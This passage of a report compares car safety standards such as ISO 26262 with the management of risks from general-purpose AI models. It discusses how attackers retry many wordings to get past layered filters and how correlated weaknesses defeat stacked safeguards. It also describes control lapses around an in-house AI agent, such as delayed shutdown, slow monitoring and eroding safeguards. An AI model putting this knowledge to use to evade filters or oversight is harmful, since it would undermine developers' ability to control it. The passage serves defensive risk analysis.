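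Engineers divide the limit among a system's parts. In an example from Schildbach, a control unit accounts for 3 of the 10 failures per billion hours that ASIL D allows, which leaves 7 for all the other parts. A part that exceeds the limit by itself can still be acceptable if a safeguard catches enough of its failures. In an example from In Compliance Magazine, a chip that drives a steering motor fails 28 times per billion hours. A check on the motor current catches an estimated 90% of these failures and cuts the power, so 2.8 remain. The analyst must then add the cases in which the check itself has already failed.

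These calculations are less exact than they look because data on how often components fail vary widely. A reviewer still has specific figures to recalculate.

### Why software gets methods instead of a number

Software errors are design mistakes, not random breakdowns, so ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, likewise does not accept reliability calculations for software, according to Van Eikema Hommes (2016) in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*. ISO 26262 relies on the assumption that sufficiently rigorous development will leave few enough faults, and it does not require anyone to measure how many remain.

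Little evidence supports that assumption. *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) describes statement and branch coverage as poor measures of how well a set of tests finds faults, and notes that even complete MC/DC does not guarantee fault-free code. Van Eikema Hommes reports that most software-related accidents come from missing or mistaken requirements rather than coding errors. This fits Ellims and Monkhouse's warning that a strict process cannot make up for wrong safety goals.

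Accident records would not easily show how much the stricter methods improve safety. ASIL D functions are more dangerous to begin with, so comparing them with ASIL A functions would mix the effect of the methods with the effect of the hazard. The tables of methods rest mainly on engineering experience. Each method could plausibly help, but copying the tables can't be expected to deliver a known amount of safety.

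### Splitting a requirement in two

Work at level D is costly, so ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement between two elements, which can then each meet a lower level. This is called decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, each written B(D) to show the original level in brackets. It can also become C(D) and A(D), or D(D) and QM(D). If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, the two parts always add up to the original.

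For example, one controller might calculate the steering command while a simpler one cuts the motor's power if the command makes no sense. Each must be able to prevent the hazard on its own, and the engineers must show that no shared cause could disable both. Two copies of the same program would not qualify. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* explains that duplication does not protect against design faults, because both copies behave in the same faulty way.

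Independence matters so much because of how probabilities combine. If two elements each fail in one dangerous situation out of 100, and do so independently, both fail in one out of 10,000. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes by assuming that a fraction β of each element's failures also affects the other:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the chance that a single element fails. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, both elements fail about once in 925 situations, nearly eleven times as often as with full independence. If half of the failures have shared causes, both fail about once in 200, so the second element only halves the risk. In Compliance Magazine cites evidence that analysts tend to treat correlated failures as independent.

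### Are layered AI safeguards independent?

AI developers also rely on layers. They may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious patterns of use. If the layers were independent, several modest ones could protect as well as one very strong one, as they can in a car.

There are good reasons to doubt that an AI model and the filter guarding it fail independently. The filter is often a language model too, and it may share the same underlying model or have been trained on similar examples, so an unusual request that gets past one may well get past the other. Attackers also pose a problem that steering engineers do not face with random faults, because a person who has found a way past the first layer can keep using it while working on the second.

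Developers can test for this by measuring how the second layer performs on the cases the first missed. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1% of dangerous requests, and a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests overall but 30% of those the model answers. Then 30 in 10,000 dangerous requests get through both layers, rather than the 1 in 10,000 suggested by multiplying the two overall rates.

Layers that work in different ways should share fewer weaknesses. For cars, Salay and colleagues suggest running several pedestrian detectors with different models and training data, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. They also suggest limiting a trained component to a range of actions that engineers already know is safe. The equivalent for a general-purpose model might be a filter combined with ordinary access controls or human review. Different training data is harder to arrange, because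 large language models learn from much of the same public text. A developer has no good basis for treating two weaker safeguards as equal to a strong one until it has measured how they fail together.

### When the software is a trained model

Salay and colleagues examined 34 techniques for individual software units in the first edition of ISO 26262 and found that about 40% did not apply to a trained model. One rule, for example, bans using the same variable name for several purposes, but a neural network has no variable names. Most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied were for the lower ASILs, where they are needed least.

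In the 2018 study, Salay and Czarnecki traced the problem to two causes. Engineers can't write a complete specification of some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, and people can't read a neural network as they would read code. The study calculated how much of the standard's checking would survive each problem alone, with highly recommended methods counting double:

| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
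|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

Large language models have both problems, so by this measure at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would remain. These figures may be somewhat pessimistic, because researchers have since become better at interpreting models. Salay and colleagues proposed avoiding the mismatch by stating each requirement by its purpose. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make software easier to understand, so a standard could require accepted ways of achieving that in any kind of software.

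Standards bodies have begun to fill the gap. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, covers safety requirements, training data quality, protective architecture, testing, and the evidence for an overall safety argument. It builds on ISO 26262, so the AI still has a defined job in a particular vehicle.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general technical report on AI in safety functions, comes closer to a grading scheme. It combines usage levels with technology classes. The usage level depends on how much the AI influences a safety function, and is highest when the AI is part of the function and lower when engineers only use AI to help develop it. Existing safety standards are enough for technology in class I. They are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify other methods to fill the gap. For class III, nobody knows of a sufficient set of methods. A general-purpose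 language model in direct control of a safety function would probably belong in class III today.

In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, two specialists from Germany's Institute for Occupational Safety and Health objected that the usage levels in a draft of the report ignore how dangerous the whole system is, and that its classes ignore the features of the technology itself. The first objection would be decisive if usage levels were meant to replace an ASIL, but a project could use both. The second is more serious, because an engineer who learns that a model is in class III still does not know what to improve. The report's successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to turn the report's guidance into requirements.

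These documents do not yet form an agreed catalogue. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British engineering institution IET, states that AI has no generally agreed norms of good safety practice.

### The graded safeguards that AI has

Developers of general-purpose models do have some graded safeguards, which differ in what they grade.

| Scheme | What sets the level | What follows |
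|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | A model has reached a capability threshold, or the company cannot rule it out | Protection against misuse and against theft of the model |
| RAND's five security levels | The attackers a developer should be able to withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states | Suggested security measures for each level |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Risk tiers that the developer defines | Safeguards that the developer plans for each tier, and security against at least insiders and outside attackers other than states |

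The levels from RAND, an American research organisation, come closest to the automotive tables because they are ranked and each has a list of measures. RAND could draw up these lists because computer security already had known types of attacker and established defences. But the levels cover only the theft of a model, and a perfectly guarded model could still give dangerous help to its ordinary users.

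ASL-3 is a single set of protections, and Anthropic now relies on arguments instead of defining higher sets in advance. The Code requires a plan for each tier but mostly leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compare developers' policies with international standards on risk management. They recommend that future standards require developers to specify which safeguards apply at each level of risk, justify the choice, and report how they know the safeguards work. They also want developers to assess the remaining risk.

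No scheme yet lists AI methods that experts accept as strong enough for a given level of danger. Two developers could therefore both claim "high" protection and mean very different things, whereas two car makers working at ASIL D start from the same tables of methods.

### Safety cases as the alternative

Without an accepted list of methods to follow, a developer can make a safety case, a direct argument that its system is safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator sets goals, and the operator explains how it will meet them. This suits fast-changing industries, where a fixed list of methods would soon be out of date. Britain later extended the approach to offshore oil, railways and high-rise housing, each time after fatal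 accidents.

ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, which Salay and Czarnecki describe as a documented argument that engineers completed the required steps with enough rigor. Carmakers can use the standard's tables to support part of that argument, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to explain both what it did and why that should be enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three usual lines of argument: that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, that controls would prevent the harm if it could, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

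Safety cases can also be graded. Habli and colleagues write that people expect a more detailed argument and more evidence when a system is more critical, more novel or less certain. There is no agreed measure of how much more, so a developer and a regulator could both accept this principle and still disagree about how much detail and evidence any given system needs.

Habli and colleagues also point out that safety cases for the most advanced models usually examine what a model can do without considering where it will be used. They want a combined argument that covers the model, the system around it and the wider ethical trade-offs. A safety case for a model that recommends drug doses in a hospital would have to combine evidence about the model with evidence about how well pharmacists check the doses.

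Critics say there is little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues support safety cases but accept that organisations adopt them mostly because they seem sensible. A review after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how they can become a paperwork exercise. Van Eikema Hommes cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's objection that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is. This bias makes the choice of reviewer especially important.

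### Who checks the work

Car makers mostly check their own safety work, but ISO 26262 restricts who may do the checking. Reviewers must be independent of the developers, the project's management and the people who wrote the documents. The higher the ASIL, the more independent they must be. At level C, someone from another team must do the overall safety assessment. At level D, the assessor's management, budget and authority over the product's release must be separate from those of the department responsible. Even at level D, the assessor may work for the same company.

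Customers also require compliance with ISO 26262 in most contracts with electronics suppliers, according to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association.

Van Eikema Hommes warns that a truly independent reviewer may know too little about a design to see what is missing, and that a company may have few experts to spare. The problem is probably worse for advanced AI, because many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.

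AI developers largely rate themselves. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed what twelve developers had promised in their published frameworks, scoring each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The last column gives the score a company would get by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion.

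| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes independent oversight. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Developers could fix this without scientific advances, because other industries have long had such roles. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the companies' best practices combined would score only 28%, so developers have little to copy from one another.

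The scores measure written promises, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. They do not show whether a threshold is in the right place, a safeguard works, or a company keeps its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised in its framework. Scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. The assessment of Anthropic covers version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. The low totals are still informative about accountability, because outsiders can hold a company only to promises it has made.

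Some American states now give these promises legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because a vague promise is harder to break, the law could encourage companies to write vague frameworks unless regulators also set minimum requirements for what they contain.

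New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California allows developers 15 days to report incidents.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. In one respect this is stricter than ISO 26262, which accepts an assessor from inside the company. But the Illinois requirement depends on the developer's size, while in the car industry the reviewer's independence depends on the hazard. Auditors will also have no equivalent of the ASIL tables, so they can check whether a company kept its promises but will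 have to use their own judgement about whether those promises were strict enough.

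## Can the hazards of a general-purpose model be listed?

Engineers can rate a hazard, or decide how much work to put into reducing it, only after someone has listed it. They can list a steering system's hazards well enough to design the system. For a general-purpose model, developers can list some catastrophic scenarios, and a company that uses the model for one fixed task can list much of what could go wrong in that task. Nobody has a reliable way to list the model's other hazards.

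### Why listing works for a car part

The guideword exercise that car engineers use, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), needs a specification. The guideword "more than intended" is meaningful for a steering motor because the specification states how much torque the motor should add. McDermid, Jia and Habli explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that deviation works as a concept for conventional systems because their scope is tight, so engineers can say what the system is deviating from.

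Physical limits also make a car's hazards easier to list. In the power-steering study, 91 hazardous malfunctions led to only four hazards, because a steering system can change a car's motion in only a few ways. An incomplete list of malfunctions can therefore still produce a fairly complete set of safety goals. For instance, a corrupted sensor message that the team had overlooked would probably still make the car turn too much, too little or at the wrong moment, and the existing goals cover all of those.

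Even so, nobody can prove such a list complete. The steering team's list, for example, left out double faults. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes finding the hazards in every relevant scenario as a common difficulty of hazard analysis in general.

Hazards are also harder to list when engineers don't know where a part will be used. ISO 26262 lets a supplier analyse a component before knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor that one of them advised on, which could drive each wheel separately, drive the rear wheels through the axle, or work in other combinations. Covering all the layouts was more complex than analysing one known design. The developer of a general-purpose model has the same problem, but can't even list the model's possible uses.

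### What changes with a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model has no closed list of functions. A developer could try applying the guidewords to the function "answer the user's request". "Loss of function" would mean no answer, but "incorrect" would cover every wrong answer to every possible question. The exercise would produce a few phrases that give an engineer nothing specific to prevent. The survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that general-purpose systems can strain methods like HAZOP, which engineers developed for bounded, deterministic systems.

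Users choose what a general-purpose model is used for, so its developer also has to consider uses it never intended, including harmful ones. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Other firms can retrain a model for their own products, so it isn't always clear who counts as its user and who counts as its producer.

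A model's abilities change with each version and with the tools around it. A model that could only write code can also run it once someone gives it access to a computer. Since test results are a lower bound on what a model can do, the list may omit some abilities from the start.

The harms also do not fall into a few physical outcomes, since they range from a wrong drug dose to a manipulated election. Groups such as deaths, financial losses and violations of rights are too broad to serve as safety goals. An engineer can work out what to build and test from the goal "prevent unintended self-steering", but not from "prevent deaths".

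Past incidents reveal only some of the hazards missing from a list. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attract publicity, and future incidents need not resemble past ones. Ready-made catalogues of AI risks reduce blind spots but can seem complete when they aren't. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the relevant events cannot all be listed for the most advanced AI, and recommends inventing harmful scenarios in a structured way. This should lengthen a list, but it doesn't provide a way to judge when the list is long enough.

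### Harm without a malfunction

Even a complete list of malfunctions would leave out many of the dangers people worry about most. ISO states that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning behaviour and does not address "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. The scope of the earlier edition, which BSI reproduces, excluded nominal performance even for brakes and adaptive cruise control.

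When a model gives an attacker useful instructions, it is doing what the user asked, and no component has failed. If the developer trained the model to refuse, it is reasonable to call answering a blatant request a malfunction. But a clear explanation of how a disease spreads is the right answer for a nursing student and may slightly help someone planning harm. The text could be identical in both cases, so a specification of correct output can't separate them.

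Khlaaf makes a related criticism of AI developers who equate safety with a system doing what its makers intend. A system can meet its specification and still hurt people. In her example, an automated car must get into the correct lane before a turn. It could meet that requirement by cutting in, so a separate safety requirement forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

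### The car industry's second standard

Car makers ran into the same gap when cameras and software took over more of the driving. They responded with ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers harm from a function that engineers specified badly or that performs inadequately, even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera system may fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. ISO notes that such weaknesses are particularly relevant to machine learning.

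Engineers look for these weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. They can then improve the function, restrict it, or hand control back to the driver. They test the function in known dangerous scenarios and separately evaluate the risk from unknown ones. Because the list of hazards is normally incomplete, they also watch for new problems after launch.

Road testing is one way to evaluate the unknown scenarios. Suppose dangerous situations that nobody has foreseen arise at random, at a rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of meeting none in d kilometres is:

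P(none) = e^(−λd)

A team would have to drive about three million kilometres without meeting a hazardous situation to be 95% confident that such situations occur less than once per million kilometres on average. The team doesn't need to know what the situations are, but its test driving must resemble the driving that customers will do.

The standard also explains why an item rated QM can still cause harm. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and fellow engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm consider a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. They rated unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. But the AI that checks the road could wrongly classify the road as suitable, and the driver might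 then let go where the car needs manual steering.

They rated this event S2 for severity and C2 for controllability. The ASIL table gives that combination QM if the situation is rare, while ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk. The example establishes that a QM rating, which means only that a function's malfunctions need no extra work under ISO 26262, is not evidence that the function works well enough. It does not establish how dangerous such a feature is in practice, because Abbaspour and colleagues assumed for the sake of the example that the remaining risk was unacceptable.

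ISO 21448 still relies on a bounded setting. Engineers define an operational design domain, the set of conditions the function is designed for, such as road types, speeds and weather. The standard also excludes some causes of harm or leaves them to other standards. The right-hand column below gives rough equivalents for a general-purpose model.

| Cause of harm | Where the car industry deals with it | Example for a general-purpose model |
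|---|---|---|
| Fault in hardware or software | ISO 26262 | A bug switches off a content filter |
| Function performs inadequately | ISO 21448 | The model invents a medical fact |
| Foreseeable misuse, such as inattention | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 | A user follows legal advice without checking it |
| Attack on the system's security | ISO/SAE 21434 | A thief copies the model |
| Deliberate use that clearly violates the intended purpose | Excluded from ISO 21448 as "feature abuse" | A user seeks help with a weapon |

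Developers' thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks mostly concern the last row, where ISO 21448 doesn't help. The road-testing calculation doesn't apply either, because an attacker searches for the rare request that works, and a large random sample of harmless conversations is weak evidence of what the attacker will find.

### Giving AI an operating domain

Khlaaf proposes defining an operating domain for AI systems. She argues that without one, a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to evaluate its risk. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and she sees no reason to expect AI assessors to be able to certify a model for every conceivable task.

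Her version of the domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the problem arises, legally protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. Assessors choose an application and then work through the other categories, looking for hazards in the combinations. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups. The application is health, the affected person is the end user, the problem lies in the training data, and the protected characteristic is race. The classifier could miss a cancer on darker skin.

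Specifying a single application greatly reduces the work. Khlaaf lists 17 sample applications and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 pairs to assess before any other factor is considered. A single application leaves 19 pairs. She calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, even where the same risk appears in several, because its causes and consequences can differ.

The proposal works only as far as someone can keep the system inside its domain. A carmaker can prevent hands-off driving from starting away from approved roads. A chatbot's provider can write a domain into its terms of service, but users can still type anything. The provider could add a filter that rejects requests outside the domain, but the filter would have to classify each request correctly. It could fail in the same way as the AI in the hands-off driving example, which misjudged whether the road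 was suitable.

### Risks of models and risks of services

McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns a model and its general abilities, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a product in the setting where it is used. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers must limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are likely to be maintenance workers, and the most important protection may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they approach.

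Hazards can be listed again once a general-purpose model is given a specific use. If a hospital uses a language model only to recommend drug doses, the guidewords produce a short list of hazards: no dose, too much, too little, the wrong drug, or the wrong patient. Most errors, whatever their cause inside the model, lead to one of these. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports a similar result for a language-model tool that helps engineers analyse hazards. With the tool's use fixed, the analysis found specific problems, such as a report that goes out while errors are unresolved, and turned each one into a safety constraint.

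Developers could help by telling product makers how their models tend to fail. McDermid and colleagues suggest turning known weaknesses into general classes of deviation, which product engineers would interpret for their own setting. For example, a model may do badly on data unlike its training data. For a self-driving car trained in France, an engineer would ask whether German road signs differ in meaning or size, and whether the difference could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. They call the idea speculative, since it is much harder to say what a general-purpose model deviates from.

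Assessing every product built on a model would still miss some risks. A stolen model is dangerous whatever products its developer approved, and an attacker may use an ordinary general-purpose chatbot. These risks should be assessed for the model itself, because its developer is the only party able to control many of them.

### Mapping control instead of listing failures

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way of finding hazards that do not come from a broken part. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then map which people and machines command which others, and what feedback they receive. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for the wrong duration. Finally, they work out why each dangerous case might happen.

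In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an AI agent working inside the company that developed it. He found technical, human and organisational causes of harm that he thinks unstructured analysis could miss, such as commercial pressure to delay a shutdown. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Fixing those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

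However, Mylius took his list of hazards from an existing threat model. His analysis is therefore good evidence that STPA can find more routes to a known hazard, but weak evidence that it can find hazards nobody has considered.

A later study started from the organisation instead. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to model a typical AI developer that lets an agent write its code. They combined STPA with two related methods, one for finding gaps in a planned system of control and one for finding how everyday variation adds up to danger. They found that:

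- published policies describe controls on the agent without saying who keeps the underlying rules up to date
- a correct decision to stop the agent can come too late because of slow monitoring or approval
- safeguards can weaken gradually as exceptions accumulate and reviewers face more work
- a new model can arrive while the monitoring still fits the old one

Testing the model alone would not reveal these problems. However, the study is exploratory, and Carlucci and colleagues did not check whether the problems occur at any real company. They expect other analysts to produce different sets of hazards from the same documents.

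The analysis narrowed the hazards to eight at the system level, which seems similar to the narrowing that makes hazard analysis manageable for cars. One of the eight is that the safeguards do not match the abilities of the model in use. But a developer can only check this if it knows the relevant abilities, and the list of those is still open-ended.

### Managing a short list

Developers can also list only the worst outcomes. The EU's Code of Practice names four systemic risks and requires signatories to look for others. For each named risk, a developer can describe scenarios, set thresholds, run tests and prepare safeguards without foreseeing every way a chatbot might disappoint or mislead its users. Mylius accepts that when developers already know which hazards matter most, preventing those should come before trying to cover every hazard.

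Developers have put much less effort into finding new risks. Most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed covered two to four areas of risk, usually with no explanation for leaving out others. All twelve scored 10% or less on commitments to look for unknown kinds of risk. A few companies mentioned that testing might reveal new risks, but none described a process designed to find them.

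Comparing independent lists can give a rough estimate of how many scenarios are missing. Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios and another lists 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it may have found about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have 25, so perhaps five are missing. But if both teams had read the same papers and shared 14 scenarios, the same calculation would suggest that almost none were missing, even if both had overlooked many of the same ones. This is a problem for AI hazard lists because AI safety researchers read much of the same literature.

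A short list is still worth having, because safeguards against the listed scenarios reduce risk even if others are missing. But passing every test on the list does not show that a model is safe. Ziosi and colleagues say that a record of identified risks should also state the assumptions behind it, the methods used and the changes over time. Outsiders could then see where a developer had looked and suggest where else to look. Finding missing scenarios matters most for catastrophic harms. Car makers can add a scenario after a near miss or a minor crash, but a developer that overlooks a route to a catastrophe may get no such warning.

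## Can the likelihood and size of AI harm be put on a scale?

Once a hazard is listed, someone has to judge how often it could lead to harm and how bad the harm would be. AI developers can measure some of this after release by observing how people use their products. But estimates of misuse and catastrophe depend mostly on expert judgement, and the estimates of two careful groups can differ by a factor of ten. The automotive severity scale also has no class above a fatal injury, so one death and a pandemic would get the same rating.

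### Exposure in cars

Car engineers judge exposure from driving habits, such as how much time people spend on motorways or how often they meet icy roads. These habits change slowly, so a five-year-old figure is usually still useful, but exposure is still hard to judge. The benchmark *SAFARI* tested nine language models on cases that certified engineers had rated in industrial projects. The full collection has 3,000 cases, all involving a car that produces drive force when it should not. The best scores were 0.318 for exposure, 0.514 for severity and 0.216 for controllability, where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones.

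The exposure score was probably low because each case described the road, the weather, the speeds and the other road users, but not how common that combination was, so the models had to estimate it. Prompting them to reason step by step made the final ratings less safe, raising the share of ASIL A to C cases wrongly rated QM from 14.9% to 41.0%.

These results concern language models, so they are weak evidence about how well human engineers judge exposure. The two engineers who reviewed each case for the benchmark agreed about 90% of the time across all ratings and descriptions. However, they were reviewing existing analyses, which is easier than rating a situation from scratch.

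Automation makes driving statistics less reliable. Some researchers estimate exposure from records of human traffic, but *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out that automated vehicles may drive differently. A car that does not operate in fog, for instance, has no exposure to fog. Johansson and Sanfridson, engineers at an automated-driving company and at Volvo, argue that the ISO 26262 analysis does not directly suit automated vehicles, partly because the vehicles' own decisions change their exposure.

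### What developers can measure after release

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of exposure is the share of users or conversations for which a bad answer could do serious harm. A developer can estimate this once people are using the product. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Like automotive exposure, these figures measure how often the dangerous situation arises, whether or not the system responds badly.

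Both shares are far below 1%, the ceiling for exposure class E2. If an analyst rated a harmful reply as potentially fatal (S3) and very hard to control (C3), E2 would give ASIL B, two levels below the top. But ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

800 million × 0.07% = 560,000 people

800 million × 0.15% = 1.2 million people

At the E2 ceiling, 8 million people a week would be in the dangerous situation.

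The result also depends on what the developer counts. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages. Car analysts face a similar choice between frequency and duration. Counting users seems better where a single bad answer could be disastrous, and counting messages where each answer adds a little risk. OpenAI also warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can shift the figures considerably.

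A developer doesn't have these figures before launch, but it can use data from its previous model. This should work reasonably well if people use the new model in similar ways. Similar use is a weaker assumption when the new model can do something the old one could not, such as act on a user's behalf.

### One vehicle or the whole fleet

An ASIL reflects the situations one vehicle meets. A steering system in ten million cars gets the same level as an identical system in a thousand, although the larger fleet would probably cause far more injuries. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risk from a whole system. Engineers treat each hazard separately and consider the vehicle safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk.

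This is defensible for a driver, whose danger doesn't grow when other people buy the same car. A regulator has more reason to care about total harm, especially for AI, because a single model can serve hundreds of millions of people. A rating scheme could include both the risk to a typical user and the expected number of people harmed.

The total still doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose a million people use a system that fails each of them, on average, once in 100,000 days. If the failures are independent, about ten people experience one each day, and the daily number almost never exceeds 25. If all the failures have the same cause, the system fails all million people on one day in 100,000 and nobody on the other days. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, but emergency services could cope only with the first.

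Koopman and Widen describe how a concert overloaded a mobile phone network and caused several robotaxis to stop on a street unrelated to the event. They ask what would happen if an earthquake disrupted communications. Users of a general-purpose AI model have even more in common than robotaxis on the same phone network, because they rely on the same trained model and may receive the same faulty update on the same day. The developer can also correct the fault for everyone at once, which limits how long it lasts but not how many people it affects before the correction.

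### Attackers change the exposure

Because attackers search for requests that get past a model's safeguards, they reach the dangerous situation far more often than ordinary users do. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and an attacker tries 300 different wordings. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, unless the attacker opens more accounts. The safeguard therefore changes both how often the dangerous situation arises and what happens once it does.

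The likelihood of misuse also depends on the model's abilities, because more people will try to misuse a model that can help them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers change tactics as defences improve, so an estimate based on one kind of attack can soon be out of date.

An analysis can allow for some of this. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, assume that both the number of attackers and the number of attempts depend on what AI can do. They call the combined change "volume uplift":

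volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

In their estimates, it was largest for phishing by amateurs and for data breaches by attackers one skill level higher.

Carmakers assess a hazard as if the system had no built-in safeguards. An AI developer could do the same by estimating how many people would try to misuse a model without safeguards. This would be a cautious starting point, but the developer could rarely observe the actual number, because that would require releasing the model without safeguards.

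### The top of the severity scale

The highest severity class, S3, covers both a crash that kills one driver and an event that kills millions. An S3 event that is very rare (E1) and very hard to control (C3) gets only ASIL A in the automotive table. If an analyst judges the situation "incredible" (E0), the result is QM however many people would die. This is a serious weakness for rating unprecedented harms, because analysts can easily dismiss them as incredible.

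A regulator could add severity classes. In the illustration below, S4 starts at ten deaths, S5 at 100, and each later class at ten times the one before. Every event is rated E1 and C3. The level depends on the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability class numbers, with 7 giving A and 10 giving D. This rule reproduces the automotive table.

| Deaths in one event | Current severity and level | Extended severity | New sum | New level |
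|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3, ASIL A | S3 | 7 | A |
| 50 | S3, ASIL A | S4 | 8 | B |
| 5,000 | S3, ASIL A | S6 | 10 | D |
| 5 million | S3, ASIL A | S9 | 13 | Three steps above D |

Jackson and colleagues report that California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. On the current automotive severity scale, an event at that threshold would rate no higher than a single fatal crash.

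The extra classes would not be enough by themselves. There are no duties above level D, so somebody would have to write them. E1 would also need to be divided, because it covers both situations that arise every few years and situations that arise every few thousand years. Tenfold steps also treat ten deaths as ten times as bad as one, but many people would give extra weight to avoiding a catastrophe that a society might not recover from.

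Another repair, which Johansson and Sanfridson propose for automated vehicles, is to define several classes of consequence and limit how often each may occur. Nuclear regulators already do something similar. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, American operators must show that the annual chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000, and that of a large release of radioactivity below one in a million. In a country with 100 reactors at these limits, core damage would happen about once a century and a large release about once in 10,000 years.

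These limits apply to each reactor, so building more reactors raises the expected number of accidents. A limit for AI could instead cover all use of a model, so that the total risk allowed would not grow with the number of users. Showing that a model meets such a limit would be harder than setting it.

### Harms that injury classes leave out

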